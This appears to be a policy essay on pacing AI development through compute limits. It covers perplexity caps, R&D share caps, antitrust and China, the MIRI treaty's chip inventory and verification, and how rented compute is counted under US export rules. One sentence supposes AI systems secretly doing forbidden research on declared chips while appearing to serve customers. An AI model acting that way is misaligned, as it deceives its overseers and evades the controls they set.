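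A more serious weakness, which Pachocki also acknowledges, is that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. Companies then train models further and let them reason at length before answering, which makes them far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Thezvi points out that OpenAI's own data showed little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. An agreement that allowed models as good as GPT-4 on this measure would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI built until late 2025. A perplexity limit could usefully slow the first stage of training, but it cannot replace a limit on the research that comes afterwards.

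Pachocki did not set a first limit, a date or a verifier. He also left the milestone open, but gave the example of a successor to current methods of reading a model's written reasoning. The idea is so far one company's proposal to its competitors. Altman backed it, and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* quotes him as linking it to the White House accord of 29 September, in which six technology companies accepted voluntary safety standards.

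### Cost, antitrust law and China

Any of these limits would delay benefits as well as dangers. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, say a slowdown could hold back advances such as new medical treatments and robotic labour. In a second article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would prepare for pacing now, but shift resources away from the riskiest research only if automated AI research passed a danger threshold agreed in advance.

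A share cap partly answers this objection because a company can still sell as much use of its existing models as customers want. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, compute for customers rises from 21 to 52 per cent of the fleet, including the part that feeds training. The cap mainly holds back future models, which hurts a company most if it slows down alone. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each week of restraint gives rivals time to release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers.

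Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to slow down together. A court could treat a common cap on R&D as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, may forbid. The law firm Holland & Knight finds that existing exemptions, such as the one for cooperative research, offer only partial protection, and it advises companies to involve the government. A single company could adopt a 15 per cent cap and publish audited figures without an agreement with its competitors. Others might then follow, but a cap that binds every company probably needs legislation.

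Amodei reached the same conclusion about his own proposals in November. But President Donald Trump opposes binding limits and could veto a bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and that these would be very hard to get at present levels of concern.

A law of that kind would still apply only to American companies, and many people fear that Chinese developers would overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American ones closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs, published methods and stolen secrets, so they would also slow down if American companies did. Each step up in capability also takes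 several times as much compute as the last. If a step took ten times as much, a company that cut its R&D compute by 77 per cent would fall back by less than two-thirds of a step.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. That is plausible for a short or mild slowdown. But a delay of a full year would exceed the present lead of six to seven months, and would leave only a month or two even under the estimate of 13 to 14 months.

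## Counting the chips a country starts with

A compute limit between two rival governments would have to start from an inventory of chips that each could check for itself. An auditor checking an American company's chips could rely on American courts to open the company's records, but neither government has such power over the other.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a full treaty text for such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and want to halt work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either government could veto the decisions of a technical body that would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues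 write that the political will to adopt the treaty does not yet exist.

### The training limit and the 16-chip rule

The draft measures a training run by its number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), and bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need none. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit is below what developers had already reached. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington naval treaty as a precedent for setting the limit below that level.

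No government can count another country's operations from outside, so the draft also controls the hardware. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s must be at a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

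The draft creates no reduction liability, because neither country has to destroy a working chip under its rules. The starting count gives inspectors the list of chips to watch, which is a different purpose from that of the 1990 tank count. A government that wanted to cheat would leave chips off the list, because inspectors cannot monitor the use of a chip they don't know about.

### Declaring and gathering the chips

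Each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find its clusters and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment connecting them. The country would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a shared site and use them remotely.

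An appendix sets out a staged timetable, starting with the largest clusters.

| Clusters above (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Time a cluster of this size needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline is about as long as the smallest clusters in its group would need to finish a banned run. Larger clusters in the group could finish much sooner. A cluster of 90 would need only 130 days, but the authorities would have two years to find it. The timetable also conflicts with the 120 days in the treaty text. Two years is more realistic than 120 days for the smallest clusters, but it leaves a gap that a cheat could use.

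### What each kind of evidence can show

Factory records are the best source for the world total. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could follow new chips from these plants to the data centre, but for chips already sold, factory records show only how many were made.

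Sales records show who bought AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

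Import records are more useful when someone also counts the chips on site. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison does not show where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

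Inspectors at a declared site can match serial numbers on a random sample of chips against the register. Cameras and guarded exits can then show whether chips leave, but these checks don't cover undeclared sites.

Satellites can find some undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four below that size. The difference is mostly in the cooling equipment. A small building with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs unusually large cooling equipment, while the coolers for 1,000 look like those of a hospital or hotel. A 12-metre shipping container can hold 100 H100-equivalents.

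Even when analysts can see a site, they can only roughly estimate its capacity. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that a site's true cooling capacity may be twice or half what Epoch estimates. A site that seems to hold 50,000 H100s might hold 25,000 or 100,000.

Electricity records narrow the range of possible chip counts. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, so a site that draws 70 megawatts could have a capacity of 88 to 117 megawatts. At about a kilowatt for each H100 with its supporting equipment, that is enough for 88,000 to 117,000 chips, which still leaves an uncertainty of 29,000.

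Scher and colleagues rate electricity monitoring as very useful for finding foreign sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 megawatts around the clock. Their doubt seems justified if power use is the only evidence. But electricity monitoring can produce a list of sites to inspect, and Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings are also weak evidence of what declared machines are doing.

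That leaves informants, intercepted messages and records from other suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so the companies that sell them may know of hidden sites. Black-market listings can also help. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 Chinese online listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

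Intelligence agencies may be able to count chips more accurately than these public sources suggest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found estimates so variable that its writer hoped Washington secretly kept a credible one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from public evidence that a state actively concealing its chips could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### A balance sheet for chips

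Governments could also check a declaration by taking the number of chips made, subtracting exports, failures and retirements, and comparing the result with the number declared. The table shows this calculation for the world outside China.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the 20.2 million "chips", but the figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with 90 per cent confidence that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It puts the 660,000 at about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a total of 22 million, close to the 20.2 million. The loss rates of 2, 4 and 6 per cent are assumptions.

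| Thousand H100-equivalents | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made worldwide | 20,200 | 20,200 | 20,200 |
| Minus known Chinese holdings | 1,120 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Minus smuggled to China | 1,600 | 660 | 290 |
| Minus failed or retired | 1,049 | 737 | 376 |
| Should remain outside China | 16,431 | 17,683 | 18,414 |

If these countries together declared 17 million, their total would be 683,000 below the central estimate. China could accuse them of hiding chips. They could answer that more of their chips had failed or that smugglers had taken more to China, and the figures in the table could not disprove either claim.

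China's chip count is proportionally more uncertain. Adding the smuggled chips to the known 1.12 million and applying the same loss rates gives a total between 1.33 million and 2.67 million. A Chinese declaration of 1.4 million would fall within that range but about 300,000 below the central estimate of 1.71 million. The dispute would resemble the one over Warsaw Pact troop totals, but a full declaration would also have to list chips that reached China in breach of American export controls, and their owners might expect to lose them. With an amnesty for declared chips, owners would probably disclose more of these chips than any inspection would find.

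The draft has a sensible rule for future losses. A broken or surplus chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, and governments may buy broken chips to make sure nobody repairs them. This rule cannot establish what happened to chips before the agreement. If a country says it scrapped 5 per cent of its fleet two years earlier, inspectors may have only its own paperwork as evidence.

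### How much a small error matters

A cluster of *N* H100-equivalents running at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about *N* × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it reaches a training limit of *L* operations in about *L* / (*N* × 10¹⁵) seconds. The table applies this formula to chips missing from a world inventory of 20.2 million. The last column uses a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which Koopmanschap and Barten found in two other proposals.

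| Share of stock missed | H100-equivalents hidden | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,010,000 | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1% | 202,000 | 83 minutes | 58 days |
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 14 hours | 19 months |
| 0.01% | 2,020 | 6 days | 16 years |

Even if an inventory were 99.9 per cent complete, which would be extraordinarily hard to achieve, a hidden project using the missing chips could exceed the MIRI limit in less than a day. The same project would need more than a year and a half to exceed the higher limit, so other governments would have that long to discover it.

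These times assume that the hidden chips work as one cluster. A cheat would more likely scatter them, which slows training because data has to travel between sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest, however, that a government would readily accept a 30 per cent higher cost to spread 100,000 H100s over 20 sites. Each site would have only 5,000 chips and draw about 6 megawatts, too little for satellites to find it reliably.

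A higher training limit is thus much easier to enforce, but it also permits more capable models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. With a limit of 10²⁴, governments cannot rely on the inventory to prevent a single banned run, but the inventory could still stop a country from secretly keeping enough chips to compete with the largest developers.

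Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on how many exist, however small their share of the total. They are responding to the objection that old chips hardly matter because new production will soon dwarf them. The table supports their argument, because 202,000 hidden chips can do the same amount of training whether the world has 20 million chips or 200 million.

### What an H100-equivalent measures

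Definitions of an H100-equivalent differ. Scher and colleagues set it at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, whereas Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit operations, which the H100 performs about twice as fast.

A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but runs no faster at 8 would count as one H100-equivalent by the MIRI definition and half of one by Epoch AI's. A country with 400,000 of these chips could truthfully declare either 400,000 or 200,000 H100-equivalents. The draft also offers a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. On that measure, this chip would score twice as much at 16 bits as at 8, so the parties would have to agree to use its highest score.

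Training large models requires a lot of memory as well as speed, so the draft covers any cluster that exceeds either the speed or the memory of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Nine chips with half an H100's speed and twice its memory would total only 4.5 H100-equivalents of computing speed, but the rule would cover them because they have 1,440 gigabytes of memory.

Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have connections between them of at least 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than an internet connection outside a data centre. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would count as one cluster even if nobody had connected them. This is a useful precaution because adding cables is much easier than adding chips.

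The choice between counting chips and counting performance matters more each year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 169,000 chips into China in 2024, equivalent to 159,000 H100s, and 280,000 chips in 2025, equivalent to 480,000 H100s. The average smuggled chip therefore rose from 0.94 to 1.71 H100-equivalents. Under a ceiling of a million chips, a country that replaced the 2024 mix with the 2025 mix would increase its capacity by 82 per cent without adding a chip. A ceiling of a million H100-equivalents would allow 1.06 million chips of the 2024 mix but only about 583,000 of the 2025 mix.

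The limit should therefore be set in units of performance, such as H100-equivalents, but the register should list physical chips, because inspectors can check those by serial number. The parties would need a table for converting each type of chip into these units, and they should fix its values when they sign. Otherwise a later change in the formula would change a country's counted holdings even if no one had moved or bought a chip.

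### Chips on order, in storage or without power

The draft covers idle chips as well as working ones. For example, 17 boxed H100s in a warehouse are a covered cluster that the country must declare. That is the right rule for an inventory, because an owner can install stored chips faster than inspectors can search for them. Chips waiting for a power connection should count for the same reason.

Counting chips that a country cannot power would weaken a percentage cut. Suppose a country has a million chips but electricity for only 800,000. If it promises a 20 per cent cut and the baseline includes all its chips, it can destroy the 200,000 it could not run without losing any it was using. The parties could prevent this by listing every chip in the register but calculating the cut from those with power. The limit would then be 640,000 for all chips, running or stored. An absolute ceiling would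 avoid the problem because it would not depend on how many chips the country had stored.

The register should start with finished chips, not orders. In 1921 Hughes gave credit for half-built battleships according to the work already done, but a half-made chip may not yet have a definite owner, and a buyer may be able to cancel. If orders counted towards a baseline, a government could raise its limit with a large contract that it never meant to complete. A separate list of orders would be enough to warn of growth, because under the draft inspectors would follow new chips from fabrication until a declared site installed them. Chips in transit should stay on the sender's account until the receiver confirms their arrival, or both countries could leave them out of their counts.

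### Buying before the count

Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents and buys another 50,000 a month. Negotiators announce that they will count its chips in a year and then require a 20 per cent cut. If it keeps buying at the same rate, it will have 1.6 million at the count and a limit of 1.28 million. If it doubles its purchases, it will have 2.2 million and a limit of 1.76 million. The extra purchases raise its limit by 480,000, and even after the 20 per cent cut it will have 76 per cent more chips than on the day of the announcement.

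Under a fixed ceiling of one million H100-equivalents, a country that declares its chips honestly gains nothing by buying early, because it would have to dispose of 1.2 million instead of 600,000. It would then be tempted to hide chips.

The MIRI draft would still reward early buyers to some extent. It lets countries keep the chips they have, and its council may later limit world production to replacements and modest growth. A country that doubled its fleet before such a limit would keep its lead. If the council then shared out replacement chips in proportion to existing fleets, the lead would become permanent.

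A baseline date in the past would remove most of this reward. It would be easier to use for chips than for tanks, because chip makers and distributors have sales records, many of them outside the buyer's country. Scher and colleagues already want authorities to collect these records for the previous few years. The parties could calculate each country's limit from purchases up to the day talks began, and use a current inspection to compile the register. A buying spree after the announcement would then no longer raise any country's limit, though smuggled and resold chips would still cause disputes.

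### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

Even with a perfect inventory, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would become less strict over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations required falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows the effect if that rate continues.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed for what took 10²⁴ at the start | Time on 16 H100s |
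|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

A few months after the fourth year, the requirement would fall below 10²², and anyone could train such a model without telling the inspectors. Chips also improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so the same hidden capacity needs less electricity each year.

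Scher and colleagues answer this partly by setting a low initial compute limit. DeepSeek-V3 used three times as much compute as they would allow, so at the estimated rate the margin lasts one year. A developer following the rules could already match DeepSeek-V3 in late 2026.

They would also let the technical body lower the limits. Its head could act immediately in an emergency, though a change would lapse after 30 days unless the American and Chinese governments approved it. Lower limits could in theory offset better algorithms, but the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three. Inspectors who already struggle to find 1,000 chips would have to look for single ones, and eventually for ordinary home computers. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared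 ones.

The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep a compute limit effective. They think governments could enforce this ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

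This is the least convincing part of the plan. An algorithm doesn't need a building, and one discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut training requirements by a factor of 7.2. AI systems could also do forbidden research on declared chips while appearing to serve customers. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously pose this danger, but within a year the same worry prompted the open letter from employees of AI companies.

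Scher and Thiergart point out that better algorithms also help those with the most chips. A fixed inventory therefore remains useful if governments mainly want to know who has the most capable AI at any time, because they can keep watching the largest fleets. It is much less useful against a danger that begins at a certain level of ability, because smaller and smaller fleets will be able to reach that level as algorithms improve. If the research ban failed, the MIRI limit would probably delay a determined small group by only a few years.

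## Compute rented or held outside the count

Developers can rent chips abroad and use them over the internet, so an inventory of every chip in a country may not show who uses them. Before governments or companies can agree on a starting figure for compute, they have to decide whose total a rented chip counts toward.

Suppose a data centre in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, holds 20,000 H100s. A Malaysian firm owns and runs it, a Chinese developer rents all of it, and an American company lent the money for the chips. Apart from this cluster, the Malaysian firm has 10,000 chips, the Chinese developer 80,000 and the American company 200,000. Counting by location assigns the cluster's chips to Malaysia, while the result of counting by company depends on whether the rule assigns them to the owner, the renter or the lender.

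| A chip belongs to | Malaysian firm | Chinese developer | American company | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its owner or operator | 30,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 | 310,000 |
| its user | 10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 310,000 |
| whoever financed it | 10,000 | 80,000 | 220,000 | 310,000 |
| all of these | 30,000 | 100,000 | 220,000 | 350,000 |

The last row overstates the number of chips by 40,000 because it counts the cluster three times. Even the first row can be ambiguous, because owners often hire another firm to run a data centre, and if the American company keeps legal title until the loan is paid off, it is the owner.

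If the Chinese developer promises a 20 per cent cut in the chips it owns, its limit is 64,000. It can meet that limit by selling 16,000 chips to the Malaysian firm and renting them back. It then owns 64,000 and still uses 100,000. No chip has to move, whereas the Soviet army had to send its tanks beyond the Urals. If the cut applied to the chips the developer uses, the limit would be 80,000 and the sale would not help it comply.

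### Limits by country and by fleet

The United States had to decide whose chips to count when it wrote two export controls. These are unilateral rules for sellers and users of American technology, not agreements with China to limit compute.

The Biden administration issued the first, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in January 2025 through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It put few restrictions on close allies and blocked exports of the most advanced chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It capped chip exports to the many countries in between, including Malaysia.

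According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporters could send each such country chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit was about 49,900 H100s. A country could double this limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

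The ceiling applied to exports over a set period, so nobody needed to know how many chips a country already had. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a limit only for buyers without "validated" status, which BIS gave to approved data-centre companies.

Validated companies from the United States and its close allies had limits on their fleets instead. Under the final text, which BIS posted on its website, such a company could put no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. (A leaked draft, which Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* summarised, had 10 per cent for a single country and a first-year country ceiling of 507 million TPP. Those figures are out of date.)

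The total was the combined TPP of all advanced chips that the company, its subsidiaries and its parents owned. A company therefore could not get a second allowance by creating a subsidiary. But rented chips did not count, so a developer that rented most of its compute had a small total, no matter how much it used.

The rule limited a company's computing power outside the United States and allied countries to a quarter of its total, so every three chips it added in those countries allowed it one more elsewhere. A company with 750,000 H100s in those countries could put 250,000 elsewhere, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia. With 1.5 million there, it could put 500,000 elsewhere, including up to 140,000 in Malaysia.

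Three companies with a million H100s each could together have put 210,000 in Malaysia, more than four times the country ceiling, without using any of that ceiling. The fleet limits could keep most of a company's computing power in allied countries, but they could not cap the number of chips in Malaysia.

It is less clear what would have happened if a company retired chips at home. A company with 750,000 chips at home and 250,000 abroad would be exactly at the limit. If it scrapped 150,000 at home, the share abroad would rise to 29 per cent. The text said that a company could not "transfer or install" more than 25 per cent abroad, which seems to forbid new shipments without requiring the company to bring back chips already there.

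No company ever had to settle the point, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. BIS (2025) had given exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. The limits stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed them in November 2026. CustomsMobile, an online copy of the regulations, still listed them on 26 August 2026.

### The rented-compute rule of November 2026

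American export rules had barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but for years BIS advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not an export. Data centres in Southeast Asia could therefore buy the chips and rent them to Chinese developers. The second American rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions in this way. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November.

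The rule counts compute by who uses it. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to or for companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold to 758 H100s or 334 newer B200s, and ChinaTalk gives about 760 H100s. A data centre must add up the chips it provides across sites that share workloads as a single system, so an owner cannot avoid the rule by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

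A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese group's Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese too. BIS expects suppliers to obtain the data centre's checks on who directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre will not provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

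The words "or for" extend the count further. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), they cover a customer from an unrestricted country that rents chips and trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies a model to it. The share of that customer's compute that should count is less clear. A Singaporean start-up might rent 1,000 H100s and have one Chinese client among a hundred. Counting all 1,000 would put its data centre over the threshold, while counting 10, in proportion to its clients, would leave it far below.

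BIS also announced a second test, which can give the opposite result to the first. BIS says that since 2023 suppliers have needed a licence if a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the data centre's total compute.

| Data centre | Chips rented to Chinese companies | Share | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s | 600 | 100% | no | yes |
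| 70,000 H100s | 40,000 | 57% | yes | yes |
| 90,000 H100s | 40,000 | 44% | yes | no |

The owner in the second row could bring the Chinese companies' share below half by adding 20,000 chips for other customers, without reducing the number of chips the Chinese companies use. The fixed threshold does not have this weakness, but it applies separately to each data centre or linked group. A developer could therefore rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, for a total of 7,000, as long as no site rented more chips to other Chinese companies. The developer could not easily train one large model on them.

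The duty to get a licence falls on a different party from the one whose compute is counted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the duty applies to whoever possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. If the firm in Johor starts renting to a Chinese developer after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt.

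The text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Johor could therefore rent one in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. There is some reason to treat the two sites differently, since American authorities can much more easily inspect the one in Virginia or cut off its customers. A baseline for China's compute would still have to include the chips in Virginia, because the developer can train the same model on them.

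Existing providers have until 17 February 2027, ninety days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not define the "significant" amount of computing that triggers the duty to get a licence, although BIS seems to mean the same 12 million TPP. The firm also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, since the agency previously asked Congress for a law on remote access, which never passed.

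The rule could still change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), dated 1 December, describes the same threshold and ninety-day period as the earlier summaries. Enforcement is less certain than the wording, because BIS resisted the rule for months and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting.

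Companies could also relabel compute to qualify for an exemption. A data centre needs no licence for compute that it provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the arrangement is reported to BIS. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites that ChinaTalk discusses, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance both recommends videos and develops AI models. To enforce the exemption, BIS would have to know what the chips are used for as well as who rents them.

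### How much of China's compute is rented?

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented more than a third of their compute from data centres abroad. In November, using a new model, it put the share at about a fifth. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that Chinese companies became much less dependent on compute rented abroad in seven months.

The amount of rented compute almost certainly did not fall. Sites in Johor and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October, according to ChinaTalk's count from Epoch AI's data. The rented share could therefore have fallen only if compute inside China grew even faster, or if the new model included more of it.

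A rough calculation suggests that changes to the model explain most of the fall in the rented share from a third to a fifth. ChinaTalk's November estimate implies a rented pool of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If that is a fifth of the total, China has 6 million altogether and 4.8 million at home. If the tracked sites grew evenly by 70,000 a month, the rented pool was about 780,000 at the end of April. If that was a third of the total, China had about 1.6 million at home. Without a change in method, China's domestic stock would have had to triple in about half a year to produce the change in share.

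That growth is hard to believe, especially since ChinaTalk calls its own figures illustrative. The conclusion depends little on the assumption of even growth, because the domestic stock would have had to double even if the rented pool had been 1.2 million in April. To measure a real change, ChinaTalk would have to apply the November model to April's data.

The share also depends on which chips the total includes. The 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents are a fifth of the broader total, but ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, because rented clusters tend to be larger than clusters of Chinese-made chips.

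Suppose China promised a 20 per cent cut from a baseline of 6 million chips that included the rented chips. Its limit would be 4.8 million. If the American rule then ended all the rentals, China would meet the limit without giving up any chips at home. If the baseline left out rented chips, the limit would be 3.84 million chips at home, and China could keep renting as many as it could get. Separate limits for chips at home and chips rented abroad would avoid both results.

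Chinese companies also want to own chips abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies use abroad. Neither a count of rented chips nor a count of chips inside China would have included them.

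### A company's partners and suppliers

Under a share cap, leaving out rented chips has much the same effect as hiding chips. If a company uses 150,000 of its own million chips for capabilities R&D and rents another 200,000 from a cloud provider for the same purpose, the share used for that R&D is 29 per cent, but counting only the company's own chips gives 15 per cent.

Rented chips have to count in the renter's total, and the cloud provider must leave them out of its own. If each company may use at most 15 per cent of its chips for capabilities R&D and both count the same 200,000 rented chips, each may use 30,000 more for that work. Double counting therefore loosens a share cap, but it tightens a ceiling because the same chips use up part of both companies' allowances.

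Rentals make it harder to choose a baseline date. A company that rents 200,000 chips for six months of the year could report all of them or none, depending on the day of the count. Its average over the year would be 100,000. Chip-hours are a better unit than chips for rented compute, and cloud providers presumably already record them for their invoices.

Compute held by a subsidiary is simple to attribute when one parent owns the subsidiary outright. A joint venture is more difficult. If a rule attributed compute only to a majority owner, a venture owned equally by two companies would count toward neither. If each partner counted all of the compute, the same chips would be counted twice. The partners could instead divide the chip-hours according to whose work the venture was doing, with a fixed split for shared projects.

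A company can also buy the results of computation. It might pay a contractor to generate training data, or commission a model from a start-up that is not under the cap. The November rule's phrase "to or for" is a useful precedent because it covers training on a restricted company's behalf, even if that company never uses the chips itself. A cap could similarly count the chip-hours used for commissioned work toward the buyer's R&D total and require suppliers to report them.

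Counting a supplier's training compute toward the buyer's total would not work for a finished model that anyone can buy, because a thousand customers would each count the same training run. Counting only work done to order or sold exclusively to one buyer seems a reasonable compromise. A company could still get around this rule by quietly helping a supplier develop a product and then buying it on the open market, so auditors would need to see the company's large contracts and investments.

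### Control or location

Counting by location is easier to check because a chip can be in only one place at a time, which prevents double counting, and inspectors can visit a building without knowing who its customers are. The Malaysian government has moved in this direction. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk finds that three Johor sites account for about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants, so a few visits would cover most of that compute.

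But such a count would show only that the chips were in Malaysia. To learn that a Chinese developer was using them, someone would have to examine customer records. The November rule shows how burdensome this can be, since it requires a chip supplier to obtain information about its customer's customers, which those companies may regard as a trade secret. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises lenders as well as owners and operators to look for links to restricted countries, so its advice would apply even to the American company that financed the Johor cluster.

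The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, whoever will use them. Recipients with American parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the required contents of each report, including the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the type, TPP and quantity of the chips.

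A compute agreement could reduce the intrusion by having companies send customer records to an independent auditor instead of to chip sellers. The auditor would publish totals for each large user and leave out the names of small ones. Companies would still have to trust the auditor with their customer lists, and some countries' privacy laws might restrict sharing them.

A limit on what a country or company can do with AI is better based on the compute it controls, because a developer can train as capable a model on rented chips as on its own. The count should still begin with location. Each government would register the chips on its territory, and each data centre would then assign its chip-hours to the companies that used them and record the rest as idle.

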